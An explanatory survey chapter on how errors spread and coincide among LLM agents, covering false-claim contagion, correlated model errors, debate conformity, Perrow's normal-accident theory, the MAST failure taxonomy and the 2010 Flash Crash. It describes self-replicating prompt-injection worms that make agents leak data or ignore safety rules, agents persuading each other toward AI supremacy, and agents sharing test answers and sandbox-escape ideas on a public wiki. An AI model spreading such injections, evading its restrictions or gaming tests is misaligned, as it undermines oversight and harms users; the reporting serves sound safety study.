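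One experiment tested how links between agents affect the spread of a false claim among six copies of grok-4.3. The first agent convinced 0.67 others on average when the agents were connected in a ring, 1.33 when each had four neighbours and 1.67 when all were connected. But each agent was told how reliable its own source and its neighbours' reports were, and the model followed these numbers in all 420 decisions. Two of the six agents had sources less reliable than a neighbour's report, so a third of exposed agents adopted the claim in every arrangement. The result confirms that more links mean more exposures, but it doesn't show how readily agents believe one another when they aren't given reliability figures.

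### Agreement that outlasts its source

The effect of an exposure can depend on how many others there have been, although the simple model assumes that each has the same effect. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a model how many of its ten peers accepted a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. The chance that the model adopted the forecast followed an S-shaped curve, staying low for the first few endorsements and then rising steeply. The model was more likely than not to accept a plausible forecast only when three experts, or more than nine unreliable peers, supported it.

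If adoption works like this, one agent's error is less dangerous than the threshold implies, but an error that several agents already share is more dangerous. Agents that run on identical models tend to accept the same claims, so they can quickly come to share an error. Tight clusters also help a claim spread, since an agent in a cluster receives it from several neighbours. In simulations of 30 agents with the same average number of links, claims reached 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones. Once all the agents agreed, they kept agreeing even after the permanent believers that had convinced them were removed. Banerjee and Moghaddas used only two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the exact adoption curve may not apply to current agents.

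In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that false claims persisted here too and were much easier to introduce. They put one agent that promoted a fabricated claim among five honest ones. All six exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared collection of web pages, to which agents could add articles. They tested ten models on 540 claims about things that do not exist. Asked on their own, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of the claims. After ten rounds together, they accepted between 34% and 96%. Qwen3-32B accepted none alone but 96% in a fully connected group, so its failure rate in isolation did not predict its failure rate in a group.

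Which agents could message each other made little difference to how many finally accepted a claim. One likely reason is that the shared pages connected every agent to the promoter anyway. The honest agents also had little chance of finding contrary evidence, because the original pages never mentioned the invented things. Real searches would sometimes find such evidence.

In tests with two small models, removing the promoter after five rounds changed acceptance by less than one percentage point. Honest agents that accepted a claim published articles supporting it, which other agents could then find. But acceptance stayed high even when honest agents published nothing, so the promoter's old articles and the agents' memories were apparently enough to sustain it. Corrections worked better than removal. Qwen3-8B agents accepted 84% of claims when there were no corrections. Adding articles that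 refuted the claim cut this to 57%, and sending a correction to every agent cut it to 28%. A general reminder to think independently only lowered it to 80%.

### What an attacker can choose

An attacker can choose how a false claim is worded and where it enters the network, whereas chance determines both for an accidental error. Xie and colleagues tested the effect of wording by presenting the same kind of false claim plainly, as official policy or as an urgent security matter. The plain claims mostly failed to corrupt the final product. Those presented as policy or security matters corrupted it in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. An attacker who can also reach the hub can introduce the claim where errors spread furthest.

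Ordinary failure rates are a limited guide to how attacks spread. A test with typical mistakes estimates the average chance that one agent misleads another. An attacker can try many messages and use the one that works best, so the chance in an attack is closer to the highest value than to the average. The attacker can also design an error to copy itself, which ordinary mistakes do only by accident.

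### Self-replicating prompts

A **prompt injection** is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, which the agent follows as if its user had given it. If the instruction also makes the agent copy it into its output, it can spread to other agents that read that output. Researchers demonstrated several versions in 2024. In Morris II, named after the 1988 internet worm, an email made an assistant leak data and forward the hidden instruction to other assistants. Prompt Infection spread an instruction among agents within one system. In Agent Smith, which simulated up to a million agents interacting in random pairs, a single image spread from agent to agent and made them ignore their safety rules.

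These demonstrations showed that natural-language instructions can spread like a computer worm, but not that agents readily take up a cause and promote it. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that in earlier work of this kind, shared memory stored incoming text or images unchanged, so the copying was built into the system. They instead studied ideas that agents spread by persuading each other. In a team of six coding agents, one agent tried to convert the others to causes ranging from whale welfare to AI supremacy.

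Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The idea of AI supremacy, for example, took hold among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also usually stopped at the first agent when they could reach the others only through it. A short warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost immune to them, and Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk to be real but currently limited. It makes sense that this warning worked better than the reminder in the experiment on fabricated claims, because an agent can recognise an appeal to join a movement and spread it, while a false product description looks like any other.

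*AgentWorm* (2026) projects that between 37% and 58% of agents would remain infected even if operators cleaned half of the infected ones in every cycle. The projection combines measured success rates for one attack with a model in which every agent has five contacts per cycle. It assumes that agents mix evenly and that the attack works equally well everywhere. Operators can prevent even mixing by dividing agents into isolated groups. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) analyses the effect of this division. If each compromised agent compromises 1.5 others on average, an outbreak that takes off in a random network of 1,000 agents reaches about 58% of them. If the agents are divided into ten isolated groups of 100, the outbreak cannot spread beyond the group where it began.

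Reports from 2026 show parts of this process outside such models, but none shows a worm moving from agent to agent through deployed systems. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attack-finding system, GPT-Red, had found self-replicating injections that worked on OpenAI's models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the published examples show a single agent copying the instruction, not a chain of agents, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often than earlier models on its hardest test of direct injections, though that test does not measure spread between agents.

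False content has already spread to deployed assistants without copying itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation into paid services that had posted many articles online about a nonexistent smart wristband, which several AI assistants then recommended. Agents can also communicate through channels that nobody planned. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes 18,000 messages that agents, probably during internal testing, posted to a German wiki over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. Calculating the threshold from only the intended links between those agents would have left out the wiki.

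## Why agents fail together

Several agents can make the same mistake without passing it to one another. Suppose the three searchers that vote on heat-pump sales all open the web page that labels the 2019 figure as 2024. They all return the same wrong number, and that number wins the vote. This is a **common-cause failure**, in which components fail together because they share a model, an input or a dependency. The three pumps in the cellar share a power supply, so a power cut would stop them all.

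### Why extra agents do not help

If three searchers are each wrong 10% of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Suppose instead that 3 of those 10 percentage points come from pages that mislead all three searchers. In the other 97% of cases, each searcher fails independently with probability 0.07/0.97, or about 7.2%, and at least two of the three are wrong about 1.5% of the time. The majority is then wrong with probability 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.015, or about 4.4%.

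| Searchers voting | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if 3 points have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 3.02% |

Adding searchers removes the independent errors but never brings the failure rate below 3%, because a page that misleads one searcher misleads them all. A single searcher is wrong 10% of the time in both columns, so an engineer who tested searchers one at a time could not tell which column applied. With nine searchers, an engineer who assumed that errors were independent would underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than thirty.

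Researchers often measure dependence by the correlation ρ between two models' errors, which is 0 if the models err independently. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, both are wrong with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). In the example, two searchers are both wrong 3.5% of the time instead of 1%, so ρ is about 0.28, which is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average of 0.25 when 15 open-weight models judged false claims. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions for 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1.

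### Sources of shared error

Agents that run on the same model have the same knowledge gaps. A majority vote among several answers from one model removes occasional mistakes, but not a mistake the model makes nearly every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions in sets of 50. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more answers in the set agreed, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. Agreement was least informative for the most consistent frontier model.

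Models from different companies can share errors too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) found little diversity among 38 models from 20 providers. They suspect the developers use similar data, architectures and methods, and perhaps train their models on one another's output.

Agents also share inputs, so an error in the request, a common prompt or the top search results reaches every agent, whatever model it runs on. Such shared errors did the most damage in the REPA experiments. Finally, agents may depend on the same cloud service. An outage is easier to notice than an input error because it usually produces missing answers instead of wrong ones, but a backup in the same cloud may also fail.

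### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but one model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

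Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

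Shared wrong answers can become rarer even as this trend continues. Suppose two older models are both wrong on the same 20 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer to 8 of them, while two newer models are both wrong on 5 and give the same wrong answer to 3. Agreement on errors has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of shared wrong answers has fallen from 8 to 3. The newer models make fewer mistakes, but comparing their answers exposes a smaller share of them.

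The questions may explain part of the agreement. Kim, Garg and colleagues point out that some wrong options are nearly right, and better models may be more likely to choose them. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for the trend. The test is occasionally at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, which the answer key marked wrong. In six, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases were exceptional, as all 37 models missed 160 questions on that test.

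Different models still seem to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

### Votes and reviews by models that err alike

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), converts k voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be worth at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

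The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% predicted for independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that the human majority did not share. But Kohli estimated that shared difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

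Chen measured the equivalent of the 3% floor in the searcher example. If β is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong, no vote or other rule that selects one model's answer can be right more than 1 − β of the time. In a test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, there were 17 mathematics problems out of 330 that every model got wrong. That is 5.2%, though with so few problems the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%.

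Knowing exactly how often each pair of models fails together is not enough to predict how often a larger group's majority vote will be wrong. Suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 20 wrong, and every pair has ten errors in common. If all three models miss the same ten questions, the majority is wrong on ten. If each pair misses a different ten, all three never miss the same question, but the majority is wrong on thirty. Both cases have the same error rates and correlations, so an engineer has to run the whole group on the same questions to learn its failure rate.

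In the second case, the majority vote fell far short of Chen's limit. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, fewer than the best single model (90.5%). Part of the shortfall was probably because weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking each other's work. Without an answer key, a judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers by other models. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model had been right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team adjusted for accuracy.

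Choosing a reviewer from a different model family than the writer may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models by reading their judgments of claims from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but these pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With a second way of reading the activations, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

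The formula for two models shows why the benefit is small. If a writer and a reviewer each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but using a reviewer that accepts only 15% of false claims has about the same effect. A reviewer that differs more from the writer but is less accurate may be no improvement.

Whether two models come from the same family is also a rough guide to how different they are. Tieman and Markou instead measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together, which is easier when the responses are similar in structure. Groups of five models chosen by this measure gave wrong majority answers to 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

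Without an answer key, shared errors can look like reliability. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in mathematics lessons. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but 0.52 to 0.60 with human experts. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. The check misses the error if both models accept only the false statement.

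### Agents that talk themselves into agreement

Discussion can make errors coincide even if the agents' first answers were independent. In multi-agent debate, agents read one another's answers, then revise their own, usually before a final vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent was right 72.1% of the time, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the first answers, with no debate, 76.9%.

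Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which an agent tallies every answer it reads and then picks one at random, with a probability proportional to its count. The process resembles drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back with another of the same colour. One urn may drift towards red and another towards blue, but the expected share of each colour never changes. Similarly, debate does not change an agent's expected chance of being right. This result assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, which may not be true if one agent can show the others a proof.

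Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time, independently. A majority vote among them is right about 84% of the time. If they first discuss the question until they all agree, and each still has a 70% chance of being right, the vote is right only 70% of the time. If they all adopt the initial majority's answer instead, the group is right 84% of the time, the same as without discussion.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could make groups of small models from 2023 and 2024 less accurate. After a debate, one group of three fell from 40% to 28% accuracy on general academic questions, though it rose from 61% to 65% on school mathematics. Debate lowered the accuracy of every group tested on common-sense questions.

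An agent that changes its answer during a debate may not be responding to its peers. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, studied questions on which five copies of GPT-4o disagreed. When they asked the agents to reconsider without showing them any other answers, 37% of the answers changed. Agents that kept their answer in this test switched to a peer's answer in 29% of cases when they could see the others' answers. These switches corrected an error 349 times, introduced one 295 times and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority answer was right 77.35% of the time both after a full debate and after reconsideration alone, which used far fewer tokens.

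How readily agents conform depends on the model and on what the agent can see. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents for facts that take two steps to work out, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. After an agent answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of agents that gave in was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for the older Llama-3.1-8B. When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own first answer, the share for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 8% to 89%. A developer who trims old messages to save money could therefore make agents much more likely to follow one another.

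In three of the four models, agents that gave in to the majority still had clear traces of the original intermediate step (here, Spain) in their internal activations, so their stated agreement did not mean that their reasoning had changed. However, these models are small, and the debate studies mostly used older models, so the rates may be quite different for current frontier agents.

### Algorithmic monoculture

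Unrelated organisations that use the same model can also make the same errors. Economists and computer scientists call this shared use **algorithmic monoculture**. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that hiring can get worse overall when firms adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the judgment each firm used before. A good candidate whom the algorithm undervalues can no longer turn to a second firm that might judge them differently. In *Picking on the same person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues raised the related concern that systems built from shared components may reject the same people everywhere.

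Kim, Garg and colleagues tested these ideas by having 20 models rate 60 résumés and simulating firms that each interviewed the top-rated quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With a different model at each firm, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model to fill the same job, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not every exclusion is an error.

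The usual reply is that a shared model can still do less harm if it is better than the alternatives. In the simulated job market, firms were most likely to hire the strongest applicants when they used the latest models, even though these models made more similar errors than a random mix did. When all firms used the same randomly chosen model, they got worse results than under any other arrangement that used language models. But the applicants who found jobs were happier with them, because the favoured candidates had several offers.

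Suppose 100 manufacturers each commission a report on demand for heat pumps. If each uses its own model and the models are independently wrong 10% of the time, about ten reports will be wrong. If they all use one better model that is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that all 100 reports will be wrong and a 95% chance that none will be. That averages five wrong reports, so the shared model halves the average harm if every wrong report does the same damage. But it may do more harm overall if 100 manufacturers building factories for nonexistent buyers would cause a slump, while ten would only lose their own money. The manufacturers also lose the chance to discover an error by comparing reports.

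The comparison is different for a single company that can use several models and take a vote. With three independent models, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is clearly better than one model that is wrong 5% of the time. With the shared cause from the searcher example, the majority is wrong 4.4% of the time, and most of the advantage is gone.

### The outages of November 2026

Failures that occur close together may have separate causes. Within about a week in November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered its longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001, and customers of the bank JPMorgan Chase struggled to use its services. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the website Downdetector received 6.4 million outage reports from the United States in a week. Many people suspected that AI agents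 had caused the failures.

Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. The affected organisations gave different explanations. Microsoft cited a months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity. The FAA said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment, and Chase blamed an internal software bug. Downdetector had counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. If five major outages a month happened independently and at random times, about one week in nine would contain three or more, so this cluster of outages could easily be chance.

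The outages could still have shared a cause that did not determine their timing. Organisations were rushing to patch their software because AI models had become so good at finding flaws, and Gioino reports that Senator Mark Warner blamed this rush. Hasty patching could raise every organisation's failure rate without making them all fail in the same week. That should produce more outages over a longer period, but Downdetector's research chief described a falling trend and "a bit of a coincidence".

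The disruptions to each failed service's customers, by contrast, did have a common cause. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among those affected by Microsoft's outage, along with police departments and schools. This does not establish that either company's models stopped answering. But a developer who keeps one company's model as a backup for another's needs to know whether both depend on the same cloud, and cannot learn this from each model's uptime record alone.

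## Failures in which no single component is at fault

A report can mislead its reader even when every figure in it is accurate and every agent has done its job. Unlike failures in which agents share an error or pass one on, this kind does not need anything to be wrong at the start, such as a mislabelled web page. Suppose a client who wants to build a heat-pump factory asks how large the market is. The planner tells the searcher to find last year's sales, the latest complete figures, and the searcher correctly returns 2 million. The instructions given to the analyst do not mention dates, so the analyst assumes the figure is current. However, a subsidy ended in January, and sales have since fallen by a third. The reviewer, told to check the arithmetic, finds no mistakes, and the client plans the factory using last year's higher sales.

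An engineer who tested each agent against its instructions would find no failures, as with the forecast that the writer deleted. The fault seems to lie in how the work was divided, since no agent was assigned to ask what period the figures covered. But a good human analyst would have asked anyway. The analyst agent failed if we judge it by what a competent analyst would do, but not if we judge it by its instructions, and most evidence on such failures can be read either way.

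*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a chain of agents that estimated probabilities for prediction markets. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence.

### Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents however well people run them. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and stuck open. A light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought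 it meant the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor held too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

Each of these failures was small, and the plant could probably have survived any one of them. Nobody had foreseen the combination, and the operators could not work out what was happening in time. Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties. **Interactive complexity** means that components affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. **Tight coupling** means that one event leads quickly to the next, with a fixed order of steps, little slack and few chances to pause or improvise. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but simple enough that engineers can foresee most of the ways it could fail.

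Perrow held that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident, because designers cannot anticipate every combination of small failures and operators cannot stop one that they do not understand. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, far more than anyone could test. He called such accidents inevitable, though they may be very rare. He also argued that managers can hardly meet the demands of both properties, because complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their own judgment, while tight coupling calls for central control and strict obedience.

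Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another component that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Backups can also make workers less careful, or encourage managers to run a plant faster.

AI agents could become safety devices of this kind. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, considers a proposal to let agents respond first when a company's software breaks down. He expects them to fix many problems but worries that when they cannot fix one, they might make it worse before any person got involved. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done about it. Hochstein is making a prediction rather than reporting an incident.

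### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to refute Perrow. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company all ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few serious accidents. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described the habits of such **high-reliability organisations**. Staff report small anomalies, distrust simple explanations and practise recovering from errors. They normally follow the hierarchy, but in an emergency the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank. If this works, managers can escape Perrow's dilemma by switching between central and local control.

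The two schools disagree more about how far people can prevent these accidents than about what causes them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan examined the US military's handling of nuclear weapons, which had an excellent safety record, and found a series of near misses. A good record may therefore be partly due to luck. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute with any safety record, since its supporters can always reply that the accident has not happened yet.

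Perrow's categories are also hard to measure. He placed industries on a chart of complexity and coupling by his own judgment, without a scale that another researcher could apply. Andrew Hopkins made this objection in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999). Without such a scale, researchers may call a system complex only after it has had a puzzling accident, and the label then neither predicts nor explains the accident. Analysts using later methods such as STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) look for specific unsafe interactions and do not need to grade whole systems.

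Agent systems seem to have high interactive complexity, though there is no scale for measuring it. Their components exchange free text, so any phrase in a message may change what the next agent does. Anthropic's engineers could not predict how small changes to their lead agent would affect its subagents. Agents can also interact through channels that nobody intended, such as the German wiki where OpenAI's agents shared test answers.

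Coupling varies much more. The report-writing system passes work on within seconds, but it can stop overnight without serious harm, and the client can ask for another draft. Agents that trade shares, make payments or delete files leave far less time to intervene and may do things that nobody can undo. By Perrow's criteria, giving agents authority to act may be riskier than adding more agents. A system that only writes reports also lacks the potential for catastrophe, his third condition for an accident worth worrying about.

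### Fourteen ways in which agent teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the most widely used study of failures in such systems. Human experts read about 150 traces without predefined categories, noted what had gone wrong and grouped the recurring problems into the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators then independently labelled 15 traces with these categories, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.88 out of 1. Finally, a language model, whose agreement with the human experts was 0.77, labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

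| Group | What went wrong | Share of failures found |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.35%) | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
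| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Verifying incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Verifying incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

One run can contain several of these failures. In one example, a supervising agent tried to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent that handled the phone had information that the app required a phone number but did not share it, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed too. One agent had information that the other needed, as when the searcher had the year of its figures and the analyst needed it.

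Few of the failures are so clearly about interaction, though. Misalignment between agents makes up about a third of the total, but the largest item in that group is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without that item, the group's share is about 19%. Disobeying instructions and repeating finished steps do not require a second agent either. Nearly every item in the table is also something an agent did wrong, so MAST's figures do not show how often systems fail without a faulty component.

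The agreement of 0.88 is high, but it comes from only 15 traces, and the annotators had refined the definitions together. It means that trained readers can apply the labels consistently, but not that the labels identify causes. The shares are even less certain, because they depend on the language model's labels and the mix of frameworks. An earlier version of the paper gave the three groups 42%, 37% and 21%.

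### What redesign fixed

If a system's design causes its failures, a better design should prevent them even with the same model. Cemri and colleagues tested this on two frameworks. One of them, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. The original version wrote 25.0% of the test programs correctly. Clearer role descriptions, which gave the senior agent the last word, raised this to 34.4%. Another redesign reached 40.6% by returning work to earlier stages until a senior agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every review comment.

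These figures correspond to only 8, 11 and 13 correct programs out of 32, so chance could account for much of the difference. The same changes had little effect on HumanEval, a larger set of short coding problems, where the success rates were 89.6%, 90.3% and 91.5%.

The second framework, AG2, solved school mathematics problems. Better prompts raised its accuracy from about 85% to 90% with GPT-4 and from 84% to 89% with GPT-4o. A new topology with a dedicated verifier raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about as much but did not significantly improve GPT-4's. So whether a design is good seems to depend on the model the agents use. Even the best version of ChatDev got about 59% of the programs wrong, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that such fixes were not enough.

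They nevertheless attribute the failures mainly to design, and cite Perrow to argue that an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is flawed. The improvements made without changing the models partly support this view. But a clearer role description may only compensate for a model that cannot infer what its role requires. A more capable model in the role of chief executive might have taken the last word without being told to.

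### Bad interactions or weak models

To test whether a team of agents fails because the model can't do the work or because the work is divided, researchers can give the whole job to a single agent running on the same model. If that agent succeeds where the team fails, the loss comes from dividing the work. *CooperBench* (2026) made this comparison with pairs of coding agents, each of which had to add one feature to the same program. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that wrote both features.

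The agents sent each other vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what the other would do. A single agent got both features right about half the time. Two agents that didn't interfere with each other should have done at least as well, since each had only half the work. Tests of each agent on its own feature would therefore have overestimated the pair's success about twofold. The models were good enough at coding but poor at working together, an ability that training could also improve. In occasional runs, agents divided roles or negotiated over parts of the code, which often led to success.

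Newer models still make several of the mistakes in MAST. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied its categories to agents that conduct investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With Kimi-K2, it occurred in 83% of failed runs and 43% of successful ones. Incorrect verification is thus associated with failure, though harder tasks could cause both.

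Single agents also still have weaknesses of their own. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 75.2% of general tasks in all three attempts, up from 70.8% for Opus 4.6. Among the tasks that models failed every time, the most common problem, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. The analyst made the same mistake with the sales figure, but the models in *Claw-Eval* made it with no other agent involved. A better model might fix the heat-pump report, but so might requiring a date on every figure.

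It may be possible to predict what kinds of failure some systems will have, even if not how often they will occur. The paper on prediction markets suggests that a system's specification may be enough to predict which of MAST's failures it is most likely to have. For example, a chain whose last agent is not required to check the evidence will tend towards false confidence. This suggestion is based on a handful of case studies from one experiment.

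### The Flash Crash of 2010

The best-documented failure among interacting automated systems happened in the US stock market and involved no language models. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

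Investors were already nervous about European debt when, at 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The fund was selling 75,000 contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. They soon held more than they wanted and began selling too, largely to one another. In 14 seconds just after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

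All this reselling counted as volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. A simplified calculation shows when this feedback makes selling keep growing. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands m times within a minute, it adds m contracts to the volume, and the algorithm sells 0.09m more in the next minute. When m is 5, each round of extra selling is less than half the size of the last, so the extra selling dies out. When m exceeds about 11, each round is larger than the last. The real market was more complicated, but this condition resembles the threshold for the spread of a false claim among agents.

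The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter and change orders, after which the price recovered. In Perrow's terms, the pause briefly loosened the coupling, which was apparently enough to stop the fall.

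In the market for individual shares, other safeguards made matters worse. Many firms had programmed their trading systems to pause when prices moved unusually fast, so that people could check what was happening. Pausing protected each firm, but when many paused at once, most of the buyers left the market. Some orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers set so far from the market price that nobody expected them to be used, and shares sold for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all made at prices at least 60% away from those moments earlier.

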